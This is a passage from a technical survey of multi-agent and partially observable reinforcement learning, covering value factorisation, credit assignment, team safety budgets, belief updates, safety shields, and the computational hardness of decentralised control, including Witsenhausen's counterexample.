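In VDN, Sunehag and colleagues add the local values, Q_tot = Σ Q_i. Training adjusts the local functions so that their sum predicts the team's return, so nobody has to design individual rewards. *QMIX* (2018) allows more flexible combinations, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team value (∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0). Both rules guarantee IGM for the learned team value, but that value may be wrong.

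*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a one-step game for two agents. The game is fully observable, and each cell of its payoff matrix gives the team reward.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is (A, A). But if the agents explore at random, action A earns an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3, while B and C each earn −4. The best additive fit ranks each agent's actions by these averages, so both agents avoid A. When Son and colleagues trained VDN, the agents chose C and B, for a reward of 0.

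Monotonic combinations cannot reproduce the game's rewards either. If agent 1 scores A above B, then the team value of (A, B) must be at least that of (B, B), but the true rewards are −12 for (A, B) and 0 for (B, B). The trained QMIX agents also avoided A, and QMIX's estimated value for (A, A) was about −8.

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) argues that the problem comes from weighting errors on all joint actions equally. It presents this game as a case where even the best monotonic fit chooses the wrong action, but that is not true for these payoffs. A table with 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else is monotonic, picks the right action and has a total squared error of 8 × 6² = 288. QMIX's training settled on a slightly worse fit, roughly −8 wherever either agent plays A and 0 elsewhere, with an error of 16² + 4 × 4² = 320.

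Their argument does hold if the best payoff is 6 instead of 8. A table that picks (A, A) still has an error of at least 288, but one that avoids A can now get as low as 259. To fix this, Rashid and colleagues multiply the errors on every joint action except the best one by a small weight α. At α = 0.1, the smallest error for a table that picks (A, A) is 28.8, and every alternative has a larger one. They prove that some positive α works for any such table, but finding the best joint action is often infeasible, so the practical versions approximate the weighting.

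QTRAN instead learns an unrestricted team value alongside the local ones. Apart from a correction that does not depend on the actions, the local values must add up to the team value at the joint action the agents would choose, and to at least the team value at every other joint action. In the game, they added up to 8.00 for (A, A) and 6.13 for (A, B). The second sum is far above the true value of −12, but this does no harm because it is still below 8. Amato cautions that QTRAN's proofs show that it satisfies IGM, not that it can represent every factorisable task. More recent methods often outperform it.

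Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) drop the monotonic rule in *Beyond Monotonicity*. They prove for one-step games that, if agents mostly take the actions they currently rate highest, solutions that violate IGM are unstable, so learning moves away from them. Their version of QMIX found the best action in a similar game with 12 in place of 8. It also beat QMIX on harder StarCraft and football tasks, which the proof does not cover.

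None of these methods gives an agent information that is missing from its own history. For IGM to hold for every combination of histories, agent i's part of the best joint action must depend only on h_i. At the blind corner from the previous section, the first robot's history is the same whether or not another robot is coming, so no function Q_1(h_1, a_1) can rank waiting first in one case and second in the other.

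### Learning without the team reward

The team reward matters after deployment only if the robots keep learning, but a robot in one aisle usually can't measure how the whole warehouse is doing.

Dobbe and colleagues' devices need no reward in the field because they copy a central optimiser's answers before deployment. But the copied rules will not adapt if conditions change, and Dobbe and colleagues warn that applying them repeatedly may make the system unstable.

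Another option is to give each agent its own reward. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes games with one common reward from the more general kind in which every agent has its own reward function. Individual rewards make credit easier to assign, but they change what the agents optimise. Foerster and colleagues note that such rewards often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice for the greater good, for example when a robot should give up its own delivery to clear an aisle. In the wildfire experiment, the local reward produced about a third of the improvement that the exact difference reward did. It rewarded work near the fire even when the work saved nothing, and it rewarded two crews for treating the same cell.

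Neighbour averaging is meant to recover the team objective from private rewards. Suppose the team's score is the average of the robots' individual rewards, and three robots in a row have just received 9, 0 and 0. Only adjacent robots can communicate. In each round, every robot moves its number towards each neighbour's by a third of the difference between them. The numbers become 6, 3 and 0, then 5, 3 and 1, and approach 3, the team average, without any robot collecting all the rewards.

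Learning algorithms of this type usually average the parameters of the robots' critics instead of the rewards. Each robot updates its critic with its own reward, then averages the parameters with those of its neighbours. The robots do not need to observe the team reward, but their communication network must stay connected over time. The standard convergence proofs assume that every robot observes the global state and all robots' actions, so they do not cover robots with only local observations.

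### One safety budget for the whole team

Safety costs can also apply to the team as a whole. Suppose a warehouse allows its three robots a combined average of 0.09 shelf collisions per shift. Robot 1 works in a crowded aisle and cannot get below 0.05 without stopping. Robots 2 and 3 work in open areas and can stay at 0.01 each, so the total is 0.07, which is within the limit. An equal split would allow each robot 0.03, which would force robot 1 to stop and let the others triple their risk unnecessarily. The operator also cannot set better shares permanently if the robots swap areas.

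Training also requires choosing how much of each violation's penalty each agent should receive. With difference rewards, the agents' individual penalties need not add up to the total. For example, if two robots collide and either could have prevented it by waiting, each receives the full penalty for the collision.

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) keeps one budget for the team and divides the penalty according to each agent's influence. The requirement has the form "always keep the safety margin at or above zero", where the margin might be the clearance between a shared load and an obstacle. The cost of a run is its worst violation, so if the load is too close by 0, 2, 5, 3 and 6 cm at successive steps, the cost is 6.

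SafeDiSTL first assigns this cost to the steps at which the worst violation so far increased. In the example, the increments are 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 6. It then computes how strongly each agent's action at that step affected the safety margin over the whole run, by differentiating a smoothed version of the margin through a model of the physics. With z_i,t as the size of this derivative and Δc_t as the increment, agent i's cost is

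c_i,t = N Δc_t × z_i,t / Σ_j z_j,t.

If three agents have 60%, 30% and 10% of the influence on an increment of 3, their costs are 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which average 3. Each agent's policy update uses its own cost, but the multiplier that weights cost against reward still depends on the undivided team cost.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with six training runs each. In transport, three agents push a package past one to three obstacles. In navigation, four agents pass through two barriers while staying close enough to communicate. In traffic control, six districts decide how many vehicles to send into a shared city centre without overloading it. The baselines were MAPPO, which ignores safety, and two constrained methods, MAPPO-L and MACPO. The last column shows SafeDiSTL's cost measure with the penalty divided equally.

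| Task | SafeDiSTL | MAPPO-L | MACPO | MAPPO | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle: safe success | 35.6% | 7.0% | 0% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| Transport, 2 obstacles: safe success | 16.2% | 4.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Transport, 3 obstacles: safe success | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Navigation: safe success | 43.9% | 32.8% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Traffic: completed trips relative to MAPPO | 71% | 43% | 48% | 100% | 79% |

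"Safe success" means the team reached the goal without violating the shared constraint. SafeDiSTL leads by 11.1 percentage points in navigation. With three obstacles, its lead over MAPPO-L is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Equal division is the more informative comparison because MAPPO-L and MACPO differ from SafeDiSTL in other ways, such as training a separate network for each agent. With one obstacle, the equally penalised agents kept the package clear in 74% of runs but reached the goal in only 0.5%, so they were mostly safe because they did not complete the task. A different way of updating the multiplier raised their safe success to 5.6%, still far below 35.6%. In traffic, however, equal division did about as well as SafeDiSTL. It completed more trips, and both kept the time above the centre's limit to 0.5% of MAPPO's or less. This may be because all six districts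 affect the centre in much the same way, so equal shares are already close to right.

The method measures influence by the size of the derivative and ignores its direction, so an agent that pushes the package away from an obstacle can receive as large a share as one that pushes towards it. It also needs a differentiable model of the physics during training, or many extra simulations to approximate one.

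SafeDiSTL limits an average cost and gives no guarantee for single runs. Even with one obstacle, 18% of runs violated the clearance rule. The transport task also involves very little partial observability, since each agent observes the package, the goal, every obstacle and its teammates' positions and velocities. The improvement on this task is evidence about dividing responsibility, but not much about robots that cannot see one another.

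## Hidden state with one decision-maker: beliefs and safety

A single robot has no teammates to coordinate with and no shared reward to divide, so if it does worse than a robot that sees the whole state, the hidden state must be the cause. The single robot can still act sensibly by keeping a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s), and updating b after every action and observation.

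### The belief update

Suppose the robot takes action a and then receives observation o. Before it takes the observation into account, its probability of having arrived in state s′ is Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over all the states it might have started from. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of receiving o in s′ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

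The denominator, the overall probability of receiving o, is the sum of the numerators over all s′.

*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this with four cells in a row. The goal is cell 3, which the robot recognises on arrival, and the other cells look the same. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that would hit an end wall stays put. The robot starts with probability ⅓ on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its belief over the four cells becomes (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After another move east without seeing the goal, its belief becomes (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Cell 4 is now the most likely because a robot that began in cell 1 or 2 would probably have seen the goal by this point.

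The belief is all that the robot needs to remember. The expected reward for an action is Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), and the probability of each observation and the next belief also depend on the past only through b. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same prospects under any plan, and the robot loses nothing by forgetting which of them happened. This turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. (In a team, no single robot has the information to run this update for everyone.)

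The same paper's tiger problem shows that remembering only the most likely state is not enough. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. As in the two-door example above, opening the reward door gives +10 and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem starts again.

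With even odds at the start, hearing the tiger on the left once gives a probability of 0.85 that it is there. Hearing it there twice gives 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. Hearing it once on each side returns the probability to 0.5.

| Readings | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
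| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, left, left | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The tiger is most likely on the left whether the agent has heard it there once or twice, but opening the right-hand door is a good bet only after the second time. Kaelbling and colleagues found that, under the best long-run policy, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the sensor is right only 65% of the time, the agent has to wait for a lead of five.

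With the 85% sensor, this policy takes about 2.7 readings per round and opens the tiger's door in 3% of rounds. It earns about 4 points per round on average, while an agent that could see the tiger would earn 10. The policy maximises expected reward, but it would be unacceptable if the requirement were never to meet the tiger.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

There are infinitely many beliefs, so value iteration can't keep a table with one row for each. For a fixed number of steps, it can instead use conditional plans, which specify an action now and a further action for each observation that might follow. In the tiger problem, a two-step plan chooses one of three actions now and one of three after each of two possible sounds, so there are 3³ = 27 plans. A plan's expected reward is linear in the belief, so the optimal value at each belief is the highest of 27 straight lines. Only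 five of those lines are the highest at some belief.

Most problems have far more plans. With five actions and ten observations, a three-step plan specifies 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 actions, so there are 5¹¹¹ plans, or more than 10⁷⁷. Solvers discard plans that are never best, but they can't always discard enough. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers widely believe that its hardest members need more than polynomial time. An ordinary MDP of the same size can be solved in polynomial time.

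Finding an optimal policy is undecidable in general when the number of steps is unlimited, which means no algorithm can do it for every model. This matters less when the discount factor is below 1, because a long enough finite plan can then come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

Researchers have looked for conditions that make planning easier. Some assume that only a few beliefs can arise, for instance because each observation is compatible with only a few states. Others assume that old observations soon stop mattering, so the agent needs only a short memory. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, use a weaker condition that places no restriction on how the state changes. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if there is a rule D for guessing the state from a single observation that is right with probability at least ρ whatever the state is:

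Σ_o O(o | s) D(s | o) ≥ ρ for every state s.

The guess may be wrong most of the time. If a robot's camera can't tell four aisles apart, guessing among them at random gives ρ = ¼. This condition is much weaker than the one for distillation above, which required the history to reveal the state almost exactly.

Dobson and colleagues prove that a planner can then get within ε of the best expected total reward over H steps in time roughly |A||Ω||S|H/ε raised to a power proportional to log(H/ε)/ρ. This running time is called quasipolynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically. In a long enough window of recent steps, at least one guess was almost certainly correct. Given which one, the planner could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. Without that information, it stores the recent actions and observations and a probability for each possible time of the last correct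 guess.

This result is important in theory, but the algorithm is far from practical. The tiger problem, for example, has two states, three actions, two observations and a sensor that is right 85% of the time. For a problem of this size with 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted total loss of 1, the proof uses a window of 25 steps. That allows up to 12²⁵, or about 10²⁷, different records of recent actions and observations, and the stored probabilities multiply the number of possible memories much further. The speed also depends heavily on ρ. A warehouse robot that sees only its own cell would guess the cells of two teammates correctly about once in 10,000 tries, which makes the exponent thousands of times larger. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, is true, no algorithm can do fundamentally better on the whole class.

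### Acting safely in every possible state

For a hard constraint, the robot can ignore most of the information in its belief. What matters is the belief support B, the set of states that it has not ruled out. After action a and observation o, the new support is

B′ = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | a, s′) > 0}.

The update uses only whether a transition or observation is possible, not how likely it is. A shield based on this update permits an action only if the action is safe in every state in B. The shield also checks that the robot will still have a way to stay safe whatever it observes next, because a robot can be one step away from a crash that it can no longer prevent.

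*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) defines a belief as winning if some policy reaches the goal from it with probability 1 and enters a forbidden state with probability 0. Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, since an event has probability zero under a belief only if it has probability zero from every state in the support. The shield permits an action from a winning support if every support that could follow is also winning.

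An engineer can build such a shield without measuring any probabilities. If the robot only has to avoid forbidden states, the model may include transitions that never happen, which makes the shield too cautious but keeps it sound. If the model omits a transition that can happen, the guarantee fails. When the robot must also reach a goal, the set of possible transitions has to be exactly right, because the model's only route to the goal might depend on a transition that never happens.

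Finding a winning policy is decidable, unlike finding an optimal one, but it is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes exponential time. A model with only 37 states has 2³⁷ − 1 possible supports, or about 137 billion.

### When the sensor can always be wrong

In the tiger problem, the support never shrinks, because every reading is possible in both states. After ten readings on the left and none on the right, the probability that the tiger is on the right is about 3 in 100 million, but a never-fail shield still forbids opening either door. Although the agent can listen forever without breaking the rule, no policy is certain to reach the reward safely.

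A shield with a probability threshold would let the agent act. With a risk limit of 5%, the agent can open a door after two agreeing readings, while a limit of 1% requires three. The threshold must also specify the period it covers, because at a 3% risk per opening, the agent has a 78% chance of meeting the tiger at least once in 50 rounds.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield of this kind for fully observed MDPs. The shield estimates ranges for the transition probabilities from sampled data, then restricts the agent to policies that satisfy the safety formula with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the samples may be unrepresentative. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses agents whose perception is unreliable.

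Never-fail shields are useful when sensor errors are limited, so that some observations exclude some states. An engineer can also get a never-fail shield for a noisy sensor by leaving its rare errors out of the model, but the proof then covers only runs without those errors.

### Tests of shielded learning

Carr and colleagues combined their shields with deep reinforcement learning on six simulated tasks.

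| Task | Goal and what the agent can observe | States | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Cross a maze of traps, observing only whether the current cell is a trap or the exit | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without crashing or running out of energy, with noisy readings of position and battery | 270 | 6 s |
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock, after testing which rocks are dangerous | 331 | 19 s |
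| Evade | Reach a door while avoiding a faster robot, with a short range of vision | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves, seeing only nearby cells and a central corridor | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | Cross a grid past patrolling robots that move at uncertain speeds | 5,976 | 167 s |

Without a shield, an agent trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm, broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes across the six tasks. With the shield, it never broke the rule during or after training. Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input helped it learn faster but did not make it safe, because the belief support contains the states the agent might be in but not where its actions might lead.

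The shield often improved learning as well. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, so it rarely found the exit. With the shield, the same agent couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. In Evade, the shield sometimes blocked moves until the agent scanned the grid and narrowed down where the other robot could be. An expert with the global state never demonstrates this kind of information-gathering.

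Shields can also reduce an agent's reward. In Refuel, the shielded agent turned back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy. In very short episodes, an unshielded agent earned more reward by taking that risk.

Another experiment used the shield only as a training aid, removing it after 1,000 episodes. Sudden removal led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, while gradual removal led to 27 and 5. Five is far fewer than the 1,023 violations of an agent that never had a shield, but only the agents that kept the shield had a safety guarantee.

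### Building a shield in pieces

Computing one shield for a large model can take too long. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a sub-shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so its sub-shield can block moves into forbidden states there. While the agent runs, each sub-shield tracks the possible states in its own part, and the agent may take only actions that all the sub-shields permit.

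| Task and grid size | States in full model | Single shield | Sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a shield is to compute. Computing a single shield timed out for Obstacle with 401 states, but took 25 minutes for Evade with 10,368 states. The agent in Obstacle is nearly blind, so it can confuse many more combinations of states.

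The paper claims that shields can now handle models two orders of magnitude larger than before. The sizes it lists support a factor of about five, from 10,368 states to 49,235, although it gives no full size for the largest version of Evade. Agents with sub-shields had no violations, and 75% of their training runs succeeded, compared with 90% with a single shield and 25% with no shield. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded 95% of the time.

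The safety theorem guarantees that no permitted sequence of actions enters a forbidden state, but not that a permitted action always exists. Suppose the robot might be in either of two quadrants, and the only safe move is east in one and west in the other. The sub-shields for the two quadrants have no permitted move in common, so the robot has no permitted action.

### Limits on average cost

A constrained POMDP is a POMDP with a limit on expected total cost. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that remember only the last l actions and l + 1 observations. The paper treats each of these windows as a state in an ordinary constrained MDP, which existing methods can solve.

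A policy that meets the limit in this smaller model may exceed it in the original problem. The smaller model calculates the expected cost of an action using a belief for each window, which it computes as if the window had begun at the start of the run. Suppose a robot left a loading dock an hour ago and its last three readings were all "safe". The model places the robot two moves from the dock, where nothing can go wrong, but it may be next to a staircase. The model then underestimates the cost of moving on, and an algorithm that maximises reward will exploit this error.

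The error is limited if old information fades. Zaccaria and colleagues assume that whenever two different beliefs receive the same action and observation, the distance between them shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − κ, for some κ between 0 and 1. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the expected cost of any window policy then differs between the two models by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)².

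Solving the window model with the stricter limit d − δ(l) fixes this, because any policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the original limit d. Making the margin δ(l) small can require a lot of memory. At γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, the margin is 200 × 0.5^l, so reducing it to 0.05 requires l = 12. With four actions and five observations, there are then about 2 × 10¹⁶ windows.

Their learning algorithm raises the penalty on cost when the current policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. They prove the first bounds on both lost reward and excess cost in the original problem that hold for a finite number of training rounds. Apart from errors from limited memory and imperfect cost estimates, both bounds shrink like 1/√K over K rounds. However, the bounds apply to the average over the policies produced in training. If half the policies exceed the limit by 0.2 and half stay 0.2 below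 it, the average violation is zero, but the last policy may still exceed the limit.

They tested the algorithm on a 7 by 7 grid with unsafe cells, where the agent received one of five noisy observations such as "edge" or "near hazard". The limit on discounted cost was 0.692. Because they did not assume that κ was known, the main experiments used this limit without a safety margin.

| Past actions remembered (l) | Average reward | Cost above the limit |
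|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

Longer memory improved reward and safety, but even with four past actions the agent exceeded the limit by about a third. Stricter limits in the window model reduced both the true cost and the reward.

For comparison, Zaccaria and colleagues used a planner that was given the model and tracked the full belief. It earned a reward of 3.426 at a cost of 0.684, so the task is feasible for an agent that can't see its position. An agent that could see its position earned 4.162 at a cost of 0.692. Hidden state alone therefore reduced the reward by about 18%, partly because the agent stayed closer to the edge of the grid when it was unsure where the unsafe cells were. The planner met the cost limit by randomly choosing one of two policies at the start of each run, although one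 of them exceeds the limit when used alone.

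## Several agents with different observations: hardness and exact reductions

A robot in a team knows only its own actions and observations, so it cannot compute the belief that the team's pooled observations would give. It also needs to account for what its teammates have seen and will therefore do, which its own belief about the state leaves out.

### Why a belief about the state is not enough

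*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows this with a small rescue problem. A victim is equally likely to be trapped behind either of two doors. Each of two rescuers gets a private signal, "left" or "right", that is correct 80% of the time, and then picks a door. The team scores 10 if both pick the victim's door, −10 if both pick the empty one, and a penalty p if they split up. A controller that saw both signals could send both rescuers through the likelier door and would score 6 on average.

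A rescuer with a "left" signal believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is on the left. Whether to go left also depends on the other rescuer, who has a "left" signal too with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both follow their signals, they reach the victim together 64% of the time, enter the empty room together 4% of the time and split up 32% of the time, for an average score of 6 + 0.32p. At p = −2 this is 5.36, the best that separate rescuers can do. At p = −20 it is −0.4, so they do better by ignoring their signals and agreeing beforehand to go left, which scores 0 on average. The best way to act therefore changes with p, even though the signals and beliefs stay the same.

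To predict the result of an action, an agent therefore needs a joint distribution over the state and its teammates' histories, and must know how the teammates act on those histories. If the agents choose their policies separately, each must also consider what the others believe about its history, what they believe about its beliefs, and so on without end. A central planner can stop this regress by fixing all the local policies in advance, but it has to choose them together. Each agent then knows its teammates' policies, though not what they have observed.

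### Counting joint policies

In Dec-Tiger, a two-agent version of the tiger problem, each agent can listen or open either door and hears its own noisy sound on the left or right. Over three steps, a deterministic policy specifies one action at the start, one after each of the two possible sounds, and one after each of the four possible sequences of two sounds. That makes seven choices among three actions, or 3⁷ = 2,187 policies per agent and about 4.8 million policy pairs. A fourth step raises the number of choices to 15, giving about 14 million policies per agent and about 2 × 10¹⁴ policy pairs.

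The number of policies alone does not explain why the problem is hard, because a controller that hears both agents' sounds has far more policies to choose from and an easier problem. With nine joint actions and four joint observations, it has 9²¹, or about 10²⁰, policies over three steps. Its problem is easier because after any pooled history it can compute a belief and choose the best way to continue, regardless of what it would have done after a different history.

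Separate agents cannot divide the problem this way. Suppose agent 1 has heard "left" twice. The value of opening the right-hand door depends on what agent 2 does after each history it might have. Agent 2's best choice after each of those histories depends in turn on what agent 1 does after each of its own, so all the choices at a given step depend on one another.

### The proof for two agents

Bernstein and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. They show that, with two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected reward of at least K when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm and most likely need doubly exponential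 time. The single-agent version is only PSPACE-complete.

The proof starts from a tiling puzzle. The input is a set of tile types, rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other, and a grid size n. The task is to decide whether tiles can fill the n × n grid without breaking a rule, with a given tile in the top left corner. The puzzle is hard because n is written in binary, so a short description can specify an enormous grid.

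Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game that works like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The environment draws two cells at random. Agent 1 observes the coordinates of one cell, one bit at a time, and agent 2 observes those of the other. Each agent then names a tile for its cell. If the cells are the same, the tiles must match; if the cells are neighbours, the tiles must be compatible; and the top left corner must have its given tile. The reward is −1 if the answers break any of these rules and 0 otherwise.

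Neither agent knows which cell the other received, so each needs one fixed answer for every cell. The "same cell" rule forces the two sets of answers to agree. The team can therefore guarantee a reward of 0 exactly when a valid tiling exists. A controller that saw both cells could choose two compatible tiles for each pair of cells, even if its answers for different pairs were contradictory, so it would not need to find a valid tiling.

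The model stays small because its state stores only the latest bit, a counter and a few facts about how the cells relate, rather than the cells themselves. One such fact is whether one cell is directly to the left of the other. For n = 1,024, the game lasts 40 steps before the agents answer, but an agent's policy must contain a tile for each of 1,048,576 cells.

Accepting a nearly optimal policy doesn't remove the difficulty. In the tiling game, a planner that guaranteed a reward within a fixed ratio of the best would have to find a perfect policy whenever the best reward was 0. A small absolute error is easier to achieve, because one bad pair of answers among n⁴ possible pairs lowers the average reward by only 1/n⁴. But *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) cites a 2003 result by Rabinovich, Goldman and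 Rosenschein that extends the hardness to approximate solutions.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem drops to NP if the agents' observations together determine the state and no agent's actions affect another's movements or observations. In the warehouse, the robots would meet these conditions only if each one always knew its own cell and never blocked another, so that only the reward connected them. Each robot could then choose its actions as well from its current cell as from its whole history, and a policy would be short enough to write down.

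Requiring that the joint observations determine the state does not by itself make the problem easier. Bernstein and colleagues show this by adding a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action. The joint observations then determine the state, but the original two agents, who make all the decisions, know no more than before.

### Requirements without a time limit

A safety rule such as "never collide" usually applies with no time limit. For a single agent with hidden state, an algorithm can still search over belief supports to decide whether any policy always satisfies such a rule. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can answer the equivalent question for every distributed system with a temporal logic specification. The problem is undecidable even for two components that receive separate inputs and cannot communicate.

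Their proof also relies on separate questioning, but here the correct answer is the record of a running program (formally, a Turing machine). Each component receives a start signal at a time the other cannot observe. It must then output a snapshot of the program's memory at the first step, then at the second step, and so on. If both components start together, the specification requires their outputs to match. If one starts exactly one snapshot earlier, each snapshot it outputs must be the result of running the program for one step from the snapshot the other is outputting. A simple automaton can make these comparisons without any information about the program's long-run behaviour.

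Neither component knows when the other started, so both must output the true record. If the specification also requires the record to reach a halt, suitable controllers exist exactly when the program halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Requiring instead that the record never show a halt gives a pure safety problem, which controllers with unlimited memory can solve exactly when the program runs forever.

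Synthesis is decidable when the components' information is nested, so that the first has all the information the second has, the second has all the information the third has, and so on. Pnueli and Rosner showed this for pipelines, although each extra level can add another exponential to the running time. Finkbeiner and Schewe showed in 2005 that the problem is decidable for every specification if and only if the system contains no "information fork", meaning two components that can each receive information from the environment that stays hidden from the other. Two robots in different aisles form a fork when each can see something the other cannot. Engineers can still search for controllers in such systems, and some methods for local shields do so, but they may miss a solution that exists.

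### Signalling through actions

The hardness proofs use artificial problems, but optimal decentralised control can be very difficult even with only two decisions about a single number. When the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, the best central controller is linear in its observations. Many researchers expected the same to hold for separate controllers, but in 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published this two-decision problem as a counterexample.

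In Witsenhausen's problem, a number x₀ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁, at a cost of k²u₁², to produce x₁ = x₀ + u₁. Controller 2 sees only x₁ plus noise with variance 1. It subtracts u₂ for free, and the team pays the square of whatever is left, so the expected cost is

J = E[k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²].

If controller 2 also knew x₀, the cost would be zero. Controller 1 would do nothing and controller 2 would subtract x₀.

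Researchers usually study k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If controller 1 does nothing and controller 2 estimates x₁ as well as it can, the cost is 25/26, or about 0.962. The best linear controllers only reduce it to 0.96, either by shrinking x₀ by about 4% or by almost cancelling it. (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, list the best linear cost as 0.961852, which can't be right because doing nothing is cheaper.)

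Witsenhausen's alternative was for controller 1 to move every positive x₀ to +5 and every negative x₀ to −5. Controller 2 knows this, so when it observes 4.3 it can be almost certain that x₁ is 5. The remaining error is negligible and nearly all the cost comes from moving the number:

0.04 × E[(5 − |x₀|)²] ≈ 0.04 × 10.1 ≈ 0.404.

Controller 1's action now both changes the number and makes it easier for controller 2 to read. A robot does something similar if it always stops at one of two agreed places so that a teammate with a poor sensor can tell which job it has taken.

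More levels make each move shorter, but levels that are too close together are hard to distinguish. Mehmetoglu and colleagues collected the best results and improved on them with an optimisation method that starts from random assignments and gradually makes them deterministic. The table covers only the steps on the positive side of zero. "Sloped" steps keep a little of the original variation.

| Controller 1's rule | Expected cost |
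|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| One flat step | 0.404253 |
| Two steps | 0.190 |
| Four sloped steps | 0.16692319 |
| Five sloped steps | 0.16692291 |

Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, reports that a 2017 local search algorithm achieved an even lower cost. Improvements of this size suggest that the numerical searches are close to the optimum but do not prove it.

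Proved lower bounds are much further away. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) derives one using information theory. Let p be the root-mean-square size of controller 1's push. The noisy observation gives limited information about x₀, so any estimate of x₀ has a root-mean-square error of at least σ/√(1 + (σ + p)²). Controller 2's estimate of x₁ is also an estimate of x₀, and x₀ and x₁ have a root-mean-square difference of p, so its error about x₁ must be at least σ/√(1 + (σ + p)²) − p. Squaring this bound, adding the control cost k²p² and minimising over p gives a total cost of at least 0.0276, with p about 0.82. This argument alone leaves the optimum between 0.0276 and 0.1669, a factor of six.

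*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, October 2026) settles when linear controllers are optimal. They are optimal at every k when σ ≤ ½, but for larger σ only when k is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. In the standard case, σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the threshold is about 1.98, so k is far below it and no linear controller is optimal.

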